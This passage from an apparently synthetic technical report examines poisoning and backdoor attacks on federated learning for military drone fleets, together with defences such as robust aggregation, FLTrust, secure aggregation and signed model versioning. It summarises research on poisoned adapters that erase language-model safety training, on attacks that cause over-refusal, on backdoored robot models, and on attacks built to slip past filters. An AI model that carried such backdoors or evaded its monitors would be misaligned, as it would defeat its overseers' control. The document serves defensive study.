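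Here $\eta$ is the step size, $n$ is the number of images, $h_i$ is the features of image $i$, $p_{ic}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for that image, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if $c$ is the correct class and 0 if it isn't. Each class's weights therefore change by a weighted sum of the training images' features. If the features of clean images have almost no component in the trigger's direction $d$, clean training hardly changes how the head responds to the trigger. This holds exactly only for the simplest training rule. Many practical methods also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which would slowly weaken the backdoor.

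A backdoor inside the backbone can last even longer. If the fleet never retrains the backbone, the weights that respond to the trigger do not change. Training the head might accidentally break the link between that response and the wrong answer. Freezing the backbone therefore prevents poisoned updates from the fleet's own vehicles from altering it, but also preserves any fault that came with the checkpoint.

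Starting from a good pre-trained model may also help a backdoor survive, because the model needs only a few more rounds of training. Li, Wang and colleagues expected this effect but did not test it against a worse starting model. Ordinary poisoning by one client in 100 weakened over the rounds, especially on film reviews.

None of these experiments removed a malicious client partway through and then measured how fast its backdoor faded, which a commander would want to know after cancelling a captured drone's key. Fifty clean rounds did little to remove a backdoor from the starting model, so it would be unwise to assume that further training will remove one from the shared model. Reverting to a version saved before the capture is safer, if one still exists.

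### Poisoned adapters and lost safety training

The clearest evidence on poisoned adapters comes from large language models. In instruction tuning, developers train these models on requests paired with good answers. Some pairs teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which is one form of safety training. In federated instruction tuning, clients usually train LoRA adapters on their own pairs.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, gave three of ten clients training data that paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Each of the 100 training rounds used three clients chosen at random from the ten. Without an attack, an automated judge rated 66% of the model's replies to harmful requests as safe. That share fell to 26% when the malicious data came from a public dataset, and to 11% when another language model had written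 them. Helpfulness scores barely changed, so tests of ordinary usefulness would not have revealed the attack.

The attack prevented the model from learning caution from the honest clients' data. It did not have to erase existing caution, because the model started from a version of Llama 2 with no safety training.

Six existing robust aggregation rules raised the safety score by about five points at most. Ye and colleagues think this is because honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer requests fully and without refusing, so their updates look alike. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. Llama 3.1's safety score fell from 76% to 21% with two malicious clients in ten, and to 8% with five.

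The two teams seem to disagree about whether poisoned adapters are recognisable. Ye and colleagues compared the updates with one another and found no separate groups. Tao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, and it could distinguish them. Both findings can be right, since a trained classifier may detect a difference that an overall comparison misses. But somebody has to supply the labelled examples, and an enemy's attack may not resemble them.

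An attacker can also make a model too cautious. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious clients can train a shared model to refuse questions on a topic of their choice. Such an attack would be a problem for a headquarters that used a jointly trained assistant to answer questions about a particular weapon or place.

A small target detector isn't trained to refuse requests, so malicious clients have no such training to undo. The nearest military equivalent would be a model trained never to propose a marked ambulance as a target. Malicious clients could perhaps weaken that restraint in the same way, but these experiments tested only text.

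### Models that control robots

Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, put a backdoor into simulated robots that follow everyday-language instructions through photographed houses. Each house was a client. Malicious clients pasted a patch of random noise into some of their views and trained the robot to head for the patch, whatever its instructions. With plain FedAvg, the shared model chose the view with the patch 66% to 87% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% without an attack. It still followed ordinary instructions about as well as it did without the attack.

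The stronger of Zhang and colleagues' two navigation models uses CLIP, a large pre-trained model that links images with text. On one dataset, the patch controlled this model 85% to 87% of the time and the other model 68% to 71% of the time. On the second dataset, the gap was only one to seven percentage points. This hints that better pre-trained features can make a trigger easier to learn, but the study was not designed to test that, and two models are too few to settle it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not place a real object in the scene. *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a 2025 survey, still cites their work on attacks by malicious clients.

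Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Researchers have poisoned these models on real machines, but with all the training data in one place. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up and place objects, using 320 clean demonstrations and three poisoned ones. When an instruction contained the trigger word, the arm locked in one position and never completed the task. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time at every level of poisoning they tried.

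Other attacks need no trigger word. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the attacker poisons the local data used to fine-tune a pre-trained model, and the trigger is a small change in the robot arm's starting position. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the data let an attacker take over a robot's whole movement, including in trials on a real robot.

Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained vision-language-action models by federated learning but included no malicious clients. In their simulation, each of eight clients held at least 12% of the demonstrations. One hostile client would therefore control more than ten times the share of data that was enough to disable Bühler and Schutera's arm. Averaging with seven honest clients might weaken the attack, but none of these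 robot studies tested poisoning in federated learning or measured a loss of safety training.

Pre-training might help to expose an attacker. Duan and colleagues explain that a strongly pre-trained model needs only small updates to learn their simulated tasks, so an unusually large update ought to stand out. Real robots varied more, and even two sites using the same model of arm recorded wrist angles about 102 degrees apart because of differences in calibration and operators' habits. With three real sites, federated training succeeded in 43% of trials, compared with 68% for central training. If uncompromised robots differ that much, a defence that rejects unusual updates could easily reject a legitimate one.

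## Which defences against poisoned updates work, and what do they require?

With a plain average, one bad client can shift the result by any amount. Suppose ten vehicles each send a change for the same weight, and nine send 0.1 while the tenth sends 10. The average is 1.09, more than ten times what the other nine sent, and the tenth vehicle could raise it further by sending a larger number. The median, the middle value when the ten are sorted, is still 0.1.

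Robust aggregation rules, which build on this idea, stop many attacks by a minority of clients in laboratory tests. One of them, FLTrust, did so on a pre-trained model with almost no loss of accuracy. But a rule that discards unusual updates may also discard one from an honest vehicle that has just filmed something new, and there is little evidence on how often this happens.

### Norm limits, medians and Krum

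A norm limit caps the size of each update. The norm, or length, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. The aggregator shrinks any update $\Delta_k$ that is longer than a limit $c$:

$$\Delta_k \;\to\; \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 0.2, the tenth vehicle's 10 becomes 0.2 and the average falls to 0.11. The possible damage grows steadily with the share of malicious clients, so there is no threshold at which this rule suddenly fails. But one hostile vehicle in ten can still move the model by a tenth of the limit $c$ in every round, which adds up to $5c$ over 50 rounds if nothing counteracts it. A backdoor doesn't need large updates either. In the doodle experiment, the malicious clients trained normally on altered drawings and never enlarged their updates.

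The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. It works as long as most clients are honest, so it tolerates four bad clients in ten. A trimmed mean drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, which protects against up to $b$ bad clients.

Both rules work less well when honest clients' updates differ more. Suppose seven honest vehicles send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a median of 0. If three hostile vehicles all send 0.3, the median of the ten becomes 0.15, although no value lies outside the honest range. If the honest values were ten times closer together, hostile values at the edge of their range would move the median by only 0.015. Starting from a pre-trained model makes clients' updates more alike, so it should make these rules more effective, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a test result.

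Krum, a rule from 2017, picks one client's update and discards the others. With $n$ clients of which $F$ may be hostile, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - F - 2$ nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the smallest total. Its guarantee requires

$$n \ge 2F + 3$$

so it tolerates three hostile clients in ten. In that case, Krum compares each update with its five nearest neighbours. A hostile update has at most two accomplices, so at least three of its five neighbours are honest, and it can't get a good score just by resembling its accomplices.

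*A Lightweight Robust Training Method for Defending Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out two problems with Krum. Relying on a single update can bias the model towards one client's data, and distance is a poor way to identify poisoned updates when a model has many weights. For example, suppose a head has 12,810 weights and honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. Two honest updates are then about 1.13 apart. If an attacker shifts one weight by 0.5, 50 times the usual difference, the distance rises to only 1.24. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates, which reduces the bias, but it still relies on distance.

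In *CyberForce* (2023), a federated system that learns to counter malware, accuracy with Krum fell to 60% once attackers altered the updates of more than three clients. Elsewhere in the experiment, Krum was the best rule against that kind of attack. The groups had 10 or 20 clients, and Krum can tolerate at most three malicious clients in a group of ten.

These limits apply to the updates that arrive, which may be far fewer than the vehicles in the fleet.

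| Updates received | Hostile updates the median tolerates | Hostile updates Krum tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

If three of ten vehicles are hostile and jamming leaves only five able to report, the hostile vehicles may be a majority of those reporting. An enemy who controls both the jammer and the captured vehicles could arrange this. In asynchronous training without a buffer, updates arrive one at a time, so there is no group of updates for either rule to compare.

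### How FLTrust works

FLTrust judges each update against a reference that the server calculates itself. The server keeps a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, called the root set. In each round it does the following:

1. It trains a copy of the current model on the root set, in the same way as the clients train on their data. The resulting change, $\Delta_0$, is the trusted update.
2. It gives each client a trust score based on the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the trusted one. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Negative values count as zero.
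3. It rescales each client's update to the length of the trusted update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In symbols, the score and the new model are

$$s_k = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k \,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

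For example, suppose a model has two weights and the trusted update is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Client A sends (0.6, 0.8), which points in exactly the trusted direction, so FLTrust gives it a score of 1 and shrinks it to (0.3, 0.4). Client B sends (0, 2), which scores 0.8 and shrinks to (0, 0.5). Client C attacks with (−3, −4), which points the opposite way and scores 0. FLTrust then moves the model by (0.17, 0.44). A plain average with equal weights would have moved it by (−0.80, −0.40), almost entirely because of Client C.

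If every client scores zero, the server applies its own update. Otherwise the trusted update affects only the scores and the lengths.

### What FLTrust did for the doodle classifier

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran FLTrust on the same ten clients they had attacked under plain FedAvg. Their root set was 1,000 drawings from the central training data, 100 from each class.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, FedAvg | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
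|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 18.2 |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 31.3 | 4.0 | 50.1 | 26.6 |
| Backdoor | All 10 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Label flipping | 3 of 10 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 34.3 | 19.0 |
| Label flipping | All 10 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |

All figures are percentages after 50 rounds. "Weight" is the malicious clients' combined share of the average.

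Without an attacker, FLTrust's accuracy was within 0.04 points of FedAvg's, and FLTrust added 6.4% to the running time. It also withstood attacks by half of the clients, a proportion at which Krum has no guarantee and the median can fail.

FLTrust achieved this without excluding any client, since all ten received a positive score in every round. Scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest clients (an angle of roughly 65 to 68 degrees from the trusted update) and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones (roughly 73 to 81 degrees). The gap is narrow because most of a malicious client's drawings were clean, so most of its update was useful.

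With three malicious clients, FLTrust only about halved the weight of their updates but cut the backdoor's success to a twelfth. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling the updates also helped, because it stops an unusually long one from dominating a round.

When every client was malicious, the scores had no effect on the outcome. Each client's weight is its score divided by the total, so if all the scores are low, the low scores cancel out. The same would happen in a fleet with poor links. If a hostile vehicle is the only one to report in a round and scores 0.2, it receives 100% of the weight, and only the rescaling limits the damage. A designer could fix this by adding the trusted update to the average with a score of 1, which would reduce the lone vehicle's share to 17%. With that change, FLTrust would suit intermittent links better than the median or Krum, because it can judge an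 update that arrives alone.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The root set and the global test set came from the same collection of drawings, the attackers made no attempt to evade FLTrust, and each configuration ran only once. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising slowly at the end, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50. The experiment also doesn't show whether FLTrust would help against a single captured drone, because one malicious client in ten had almost no effect even without a defence.

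### When the root set no longer resembles the battlefield

A developer who fine-tunes the model centrally already has labelled pictures and can set some aside as a root set with little extra effort. *XFED* objects that a trusted root set violates a basic principle of federated learning, which forbids the server to store client data. This objection has little force when the pictures come from the developer's own training data.

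A more serious problem is that the pictures in the root set go out of date. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble further training on those pictures. If they show vehicles in a summer forest and the fleet moves into snow, honest updates may lie almost at right angles to the trusted one. Perifanis and Pavlidis expect noisier trust scores when the root set differs from the clients' data. Their honest clients already scored only about 0.4 with harder drawings of the same ten classes.

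Rescaling could also slow learning. A model that already fits its root pictures well may change little when it trains on them again, depending on the training method. Rescaling then shrinks every client's update to the length of that small change, including updates from vehicles whose data could improve the model a lot.

A new class would be harder still. Suppose the developer adds a class for a new air-defence vehicle before the root set contains any pictures of it. Training on the root set lowers the new class's score on every root picture, because none of them shows the new vehicle. A drone that has filmed the vehicle sends an update that raises the same score. The honest update and the trusted one therefore tend to point in opposite directions in the part of the head that matters most, which lowers the drone's trust score because it has learned the new class.

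The obvious remedy is to add recent, carefully checked pictures to the root set. A hundred stills of 200 kilobytes each come to 20 megabytes. If the backbone is frozen, the server needs only the features, which take about half a megabyte for a hundred pictures at the doodle classifier's 1,280 features each. But someone then has to release material from a classified scene to the aggregator, which federated learning was meant to avoid. Errors in the root set are also worse than errors elsewhere. If a checker accepts a decoy as a real tank, FLTrust will give more weight to clients that make the same mistake.

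### The honest vehicle that looks like an attacker

In a hypothetical case, one weight matters only for recognising a new enemy vehicle. Nine drones have never seen the vehicle and leave the weight unchanged. The tenth has filmed it and sends an update of +0.4 for that weight. The table compares this case with the attack at the start of the section.

| Rule | Attack: nine send 0.1, one sends 10 | Discovery: nine send 0, one sends 0.4 |
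|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| Norm limit of 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Krum | 0.1 | 0 |

The three rules that completely remove the attack also completely remove the discovery, however many rounds follow. A norm limit lets some of both through. DFL-C's trust scores carry a similar risk because they are higher for updates that resemble others. None of these rules uses information about why an update is unusual.

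An experiment by Sabo and colleagues gives some idea of how much losing such a vehicle slows training. They removed two of their ten Raspberry Pi clients. One held 2,811 pictures of one class and the other held 3,409 of another, or 56% and 68% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures of those classes. The model reached 50% accuracy by round 4 with all ten clients, but took until round 7 to reach 49% without those two. Part of the delay comes from losing nearly a third of the data. The researchers were studying disconnection, but a filter that rejected the same two clients in every round would have had the same effect.

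Direct evidence on false rejection is harder to find. *A Lightweight Robust Training Method for Defending Model Poisoning Attacks* warns that anomaly detectors often produce many false positives and false negatives when data are non-IID. Its own system, FedULite, filters updates by cosine similarity. The paper reports that FedULite cuts attack success from over 90% to below 5%, lowers ordinary accuracy by at most 2% and adds about 7% to training time. In this design, a drone is the server for devices on the ground, so the hostile clients are not drones.

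Even a 2% loss could include the complete loss of a rare class. To judge a filter for military use, a buyer would need to know how often it rejects each honest client and how accurate the final model is on each client's own data.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a modest error rate also rejects more honest updates than hostile ones. In an invented example, 10 of a fleet's next 1,000 updates are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile updates but wrongly rejects 6% of honest ones. It rejects 9 hostile updates and about 59 honest ones, so 87% of its rejections are mistakes. Drones flying over unfamiliar ground would probably account for many of these mistakes.

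A fleet can limit the harm by holding a suspicious update back instead of deleting it. In ground training, a person can check the footage to see whether the new vehicle is real and correctly labelled. If a second drone films the same thing, its update provides some corroboration, though a decoy could fool both. Meanwhile, the unit that made the discovery could use a separate adapter, subject to the same approval as any other version. These steps take time and labelled pictures, but they use information that the updates alone don't contain. Virginia Tech's project on military networks similarly aims to combine checks on the data, robust learning rules, and methods for making decisions when the server is out of reach, but it has not yet reported any results.

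### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Every rule described so far requires the aggregator to see each client's update, which exposes some of the information federated learning is supposed to protect. Perifanis and Pavlidis show how much a single update can reveal, even when clients train only the head.

The head adds a constant to each class's score. After one plain training step of size $\eta$ on $n$ images, the constant for class $c$ changes by

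$$\Delta b_c = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (y_{ic} - p_{ic})$$

where, as before, $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ic}$ is the model's probability for class $c$. An image of another class can only lower the constant. If the constant rises, the client must have had at least one image of class $c$.

In the test, a client trained on five private drawings from five classes. The server identified four of the classes by ranking the changes in the constants. It identified all five when it also used the size of the changes in each class's other weights, but only within a narrow range of settings. It couldn't recover the drawings themselves. Its reconstructions were generic lines, loops and stars, and had a larger pixel error than a blank canvas.

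The list of classes alone may be sensitive for an armed force, because an enemy with access to the aggregator could learn that a particular unit had just filmed a certain kind of air-defence vehicle. The result depends on conditions that favour the attacker, since the client took only one training step on very few images. Perifanis and Pavlidis also note that updates to the full model are known to leak considerably more than updates to the head.

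Secure aggregation hides individual updates and reveals only their sum. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.10, −0.10 and 0.40. A and B share the number 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 7. The clients send

- A: 0.10 + 5 + 2 = 7.10
- B: −0.10 − 5 + 7 = 1.90
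- C: 0.40 − 2 − 7 = −8.60

The three messages look meaningless, but they add up to 0.40, the correct total.

If jamming cuts off C after the others have sent their messages, A and B add up to 9.00 instead of 0. The remaining clients must then help the server remove the random numbers they shared with C, which takes more messages over the same bad links. Clients also need to take part in the same round, so the method fits poorly with asynchronous training. When only one client reports, the total is that client's update, so the method can't hide it.

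Secure aggregation also hides attackers, because the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. It can't use that sum to take a median, run Krum, calculate a trust score or check whether a client respected the norm limit. An honest server needs to inspect individual updates to find a poisoned one, but Raj and colleagues list this inspection among the things a hostile server can do when secure aggregation is absent.

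Some systems try to detect poisoned updates while keeping each client's update private. *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge* describes a system whose server calculates trust scores from sketches, short numerical summaries of the updates. The full updates go through secure aggregation, weighted by trust and amount of data. Accuracy was 99.21% with 20 clients classifying network traffic from medical devices and no attacker. The sketches still reveal a little about the updates, and a dishonest client might send a harmless sketch with a harmful update unless the system checks that they match.

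Another approach is to look for malicious updates while they are still encrypted. *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT* tests this on pictures of clothing, images of industrial defects, and records for predicting when equipment will wear out. The experiments ran on a single computer with a powerful graphics card, so they give little evidence of the computing load on a drone or a field server.

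The server could more simply use secure aggregation within groups and apply a robust rule to the group totals, but a small fleet gains little from this. With ten vehicles in five pairs, the median tolerates two bad pairs, but each pair's total still leaks private information. When Perifanis and Pavlidis combined the updates of two clients, the server inferred 83.3% of the private labels, compared with 73.3% for an uninformed guess. With five clients, it inferred 75.0%, which was worse than the 80.0% for guessing. But dividing ten vehicles into groups of five leaves only two totals, and if they disagree, the server can't tell which one is bad.

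Within one army, it is probably better to inspect the updates and guard the aggregator well, because the aggregator already belongs to the chain of command. Allies have a stronger reason to hide their updates from one another, which will make poisoned ones harder to detect.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Most defences look for updates that are too long, too far from the others or pointing the wrong way. An attacker who knows this can keep a harmful update within the normal range. *XFED* reports an attack of this kind that got past five robust aggregation rules and three other defences in tests on six datasets. The attack did not rely on knowing which defence the server used. *XFED* acknowledges that a trusted root set can help the server.

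The paper also repeats a common estimate that a successful attack needs about 20% of the clients, or two drones in a fleet of ten. Robust rules did well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, but the attackers controlled at most 1% of clients, so those results are weak evidence that the rules would protect a small fleet.

Cosine filters can also be evaded. *A Lightweight Robust Training Method for Defending Model Poisoning Attacks* cites an earlier attack that trains its harmful updates to stay aligned with the shared model's updates. The paper assumes that the attacker can't access the server's aggregation algorithm, which is doubtful for a military system that many contractors and allies help to build. Results against attackers who don't adapt are best read as an upper bound on a defence's performance.

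Engineers still consider the problem unsolved. In its May 2026 call for solutions, IEEE AESS also asks for ways to assign tasks in drone swarms that keep working despite lost nodes, malicious agents, model drift and intermittent links. DIPPER Lab, a research group at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, reviewed 140 studies of poisoning in federated networks of small devices and found that many defences assume identical devices and perfect networks, which a fleet under jamming doesn't have.

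### Cosine filters on physical hardware

A simpler cosine filter compares each update with the average of the updates and excludes those that point in a different direction. It is easy to deploy because it needs no root set, but it depends on an honest majority and has no outside reference for recognising an honest vehicle whose updates differ from the rest.

*FedMamba-IoMT* tests a cosine filter on network-traffic data, with 30% of clients sending enlarged malicious updates. Accuracy was 93.75% with the filter and 78.62% with plain FedAvg. Some of that gap may come from other parts of the system, which outperformed FedAvg even without the filter when 20% of clients flipped labels (93.86% against 91.45%). Adding the filter in that test raised the system's accuracy to 97.62%.

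Researchers have also tried a cosine filter on a small physical network running ROS2, a widely used software toolkit for robots. A laptop combined updates from several Raspberry Pi boards, which trained MobileNetV3-Small, a neural network designed for phones, to read handwritten digits. One board attacked by reversing the sign of its update.

| Condition | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 93% | about 34 minutes |
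| FedAvg, attack | 11% | |
| Cosine filter, attack | about 90% | about 35 minutes |

A single hostile board reduced the undefended model's accuracy to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten digits. The filter restored most of the accuracy and added about a minute of running time, while the model sent between machines stayed at about 7.15 megabytes. These results are good evidence that inexpensive computers can run such a defence.

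The attack was about the easiest for a cosine filter to catch, because a reversed update points in exactly the opposite direction from the honest update it came from. A backdoor update trained mostly on clean pictures would be much closer to the honest updates, as FLTrust's trust scores showed. The test also ran on networked computer boards and did not involve drones losing their links in flight.

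The researchers report a false positive rate of about 0.01 and a false negative rate of about 0.10. These are error rates for the digit classifier, not for the filter's detection of attackers. A ten-class model that is right 90% of the time misses about 10% of each digit, and if its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each class has a false positive rate of about 1.1%. Neither rate measures how many honest updates the filter rejected. A more useful test for a fleet would give one honest board digits that the others never see, and record how often the filter rejects its updates.

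## Who controls which model version a disconnected vehicle runs?

Robust aggregation limits what goes into a new shared model, but it does not determine which vehicles run that model. Nobody can make that decision remotely for a vehicle that is out of contact. An armed force has to decide in advance which version the vehicle carries at departure and what rules it follows for accepting, keeping or abandoning a version later.

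Most of the methods for controlling which model version a disconnected vehicle runs come from ordinary software updates. The public evidence that anyone applies them to federated learning on military vehicles comes from a developer, Scaleout. The US Navy has a better-documented system for updating models, but the Navy trains those models centrally.

### From candidate to approved version

What the aggregator produces is only a candidate. Suppose a fleet flies version 12 and the aggregator has a candidate for version 13. A careful release goes as follows:

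1. In a benchmark test, a ground computer runs the candidate on a fixed set of labelled pictures and compares its results with version 12's.
2. In shadow mode, the candidate runs beside version 12 on new footage. The vehicle acts only on version 12's answers, while software records where the two models differ.
3. An authorised person reads the results and approves or rejects the candidate.
4. That person, or a system acting on the decision, signs the model file.
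5. A few vehicles receive version 13 first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.
6. A log records what went into the version, who approved it and which vehicles have it.

Scaleout's stated practice includes the first three steps. Hellander told TechRadar that a site tests its retrained model against a benchmark and "can" also run it in shadow mode before an operator approves it. Signing is also optional, since Scaleout offers it only to "enterprise tier" customers. This is a developer's account, and it includes no pass mark or count of rejected candidates.

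Shadow mode saves labelling work. If the two models examine 10,000 objects and disagree on 200, a person needs to check only those 200. If the candidate is right on 130 of them and version 12 on the other 70, the candidate made 60 fewer errors. But nobody checks the 9,800 objects on which the models agreed, including any that both got wrong. A backdoor also stays hidden unless its trigger appears, and shadow mode can't show where the vehicle would have gone if it had acted on the candidate's answers.

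A small drone may lack the computing power to run two models at once. In Scaleout's Arctic test, the detection pipeline took about 30 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame, so a second, equally slow pipeline could process at most about one frame in ten. A ground node could run the candidate model on recorded footage instead.

Hellander's warning about uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission makes sense because a drone that changes its own weights in flight skips all of these steps. If the drone then attacks the wrong vehicle, investigators may be unable to recover the weights it was using. He calls the goal "verifiable control", which means being able to tell afterwards which version each vehicle used, how it was produced, what limits applied to it and who approved it.

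The automatic merging described in Scaleout's brochure is compatible with Hellander's position only if someone still has to approve the merged model before it is used. *Scaleout Systems AB*, a company profile on the website of the Swedish defence industry association SOFF, also advertises models personalised for each node. If 40 vehicles each had their own adapter, someone would have to approve 40 versions.

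Staged release limits the damage from a fault that every test missed. If four of 40 vehicles fly version 13 for a week before the others get it, the fault reaches only those four. Red Hat advertises that one operator can update an entire fleet and manage thousands of devices, but this also means that one operator's mistake could reach all of them.

### The Navy's central alternative

Project AMMO, run by the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), supplies models that find mines and other targets in data from unmanned underwater vehicles. Verdict (2024) reports that the project began in 2022 because existing models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Five software companies built the tools for tracking, retraining and redeploying the models. According to NIWC Pacific's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source Award*, a Navy contract notice, these tools run in a government cloud.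 The vehicles supply data and receive new versions, but nothing in the public accounts indicates that they train the models themselves.

Updating a model used to take up to six months, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026). In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. ExecutiveBiz reports that the tools cut update time by 97%. That would reduce six months to about five and a half days, which fits the claim by Domino Data Lab, the lead contractor, that an update now takes days.

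The company's chief operating officer says that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. His example is hypothetical, and a year is twice the old update time given in the same article. gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* quotes a DIU official who says the project helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor, which is a different measure from update time. All these figures come from the project's sponsors or its contractor, without accuracy results.

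AMMO is well past the trial stage. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports an award that extended the work beyond mine countermeasures. The Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in late April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. No comparable order has followed Scaleout's NATO project.

Central training makes versions easier to track, because each one comes from a known team and a captured vehicle cannot send a poisoned update. However, a submerged vehicle still keeps its version until it surfaces or returns. Federated learning could avoid moving sonar data to the cloud, but this would save little of the five-day cycle if testing and approval take up most of it.

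Even with central training, somebody has to keep track of the models. GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* includes a call for registries to track which model to use in which environment, and describes this as "an ongoing challenge".

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a computer calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. It then combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make a new one.

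A valid signature on version 13 proves only that someone with the private key signed that exact file. It doesn't prove that the model passed a test, that no newer version exists, or that the vehicle has loaded the file into its detector.

The meaning of the signature depends on who holds the key. If the aggregator signs every model it produces, an enemy who controls the aggregator can get a valid signature on any model he makes. The signature also records the approving officer's decision if only that officer holds the key and it is never stored or used on the aggregator.

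Developers often convert a model to suit the vehicle's chip, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. The converted model has a different hash and sometimes gives slightly different answers, so it is the one to test and sign.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in 2025. A model often consists of several files, so the signature covers a list of their hashes. It helps a buyer confirm that a public checkpoint came from its stated publisher, though a checkpoint the publisher had poisoned, knowingly or not, would also pass. The signature also doesn't prevent the reuse of old models, because version 9's signature still verifies after version 13 is released.

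### Separate keys, version numbers and expiry dates

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates from 2009, guards against old versions as well as forged ones. It works with any kind of file, so it can deliver a model as easily as a program. It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys, as its *Roles and metadata* explains. The last column of the table applies these roles to a fleet.

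| Role | What it signs | Where the key belongs | Use in a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline | Replacing stolen keys |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of released files | Offline | Releasing an approved version |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current lists | Preferably offline | Keeping matching parts together |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of the latest snapshot | Online | Showing that the lists are current |

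An online key is easier to steal because it is stored on a connected computer that signs automatically. The framework therefore forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

A role can also require several signatures. If each of three officers independently has a 5% chance of losing a key to the enemy, requiring two of their signatures cuts the chance of a forged release from 5% with a single key to about 0.7%. However, two officers must then be available to approve anything, including an urgent recall.

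The snapshot role is useful when a model is built from parts. A vehicle might receive version 12's backbone and version 13's head, each with a valid signature, although nobody tested them together. The snapshot records which lists belong together, so the vehicle can reject the mixture.

The timestamp role protects against a freeze attack, in which an enemy keeps sending an old list so that the vehicle never learns of a newer one. Timestamps expire quickly, so a vehicle that stops receiving new ones can tell that something is wrong. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the signing-tools project Sigstore, calls these regular "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a narrow threat. Heartbeats are less informative for a fleet under jamming, where missing some is normal. The specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the link can always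 block updates.

Uptane adapts these ideas to cars, which contain many small computers, and uses two repositories. The Image repository holds released files and their signatures, and its signing keys can stay offline. The Director is an automated service with online keys that reads each vehicle's signed report of what it has installed and sends instructions for what to install next. Computers that perform full verification check both repositories. An enemy who seizes only the Director can therefore choose among files already released, but can't add his own.

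The Director can give different vehicles different instructions, so it could also manage a staged release. Uptane recommends letting its automated processes add records to the database but not change or delete existing ones. The same rule is sensible for a fleet's log.

*An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* lists network connectivity to the servers as the first precondition for using Uptane, which a fleet under jamming can't rely on. A soldier could still carry signed files to a vehicle by hand, because the vehicle checks the signatures itself and its security doesn't depend on the courier. This works only until the signed lists expire.

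### Going back to an old version

Suppose version 13 turns out to miss vehicles in snow, and the commander wants version 12 back. An unmanned vehicle that has run version 13 will reject version 12, because it must be protected against rollback attacks, in which an enemy resends an old, validly signed version whose weaknesses he has studied. If the commander and the enemy both send the same old file with the same old signature, the vehicle can't distinguish the two orders.

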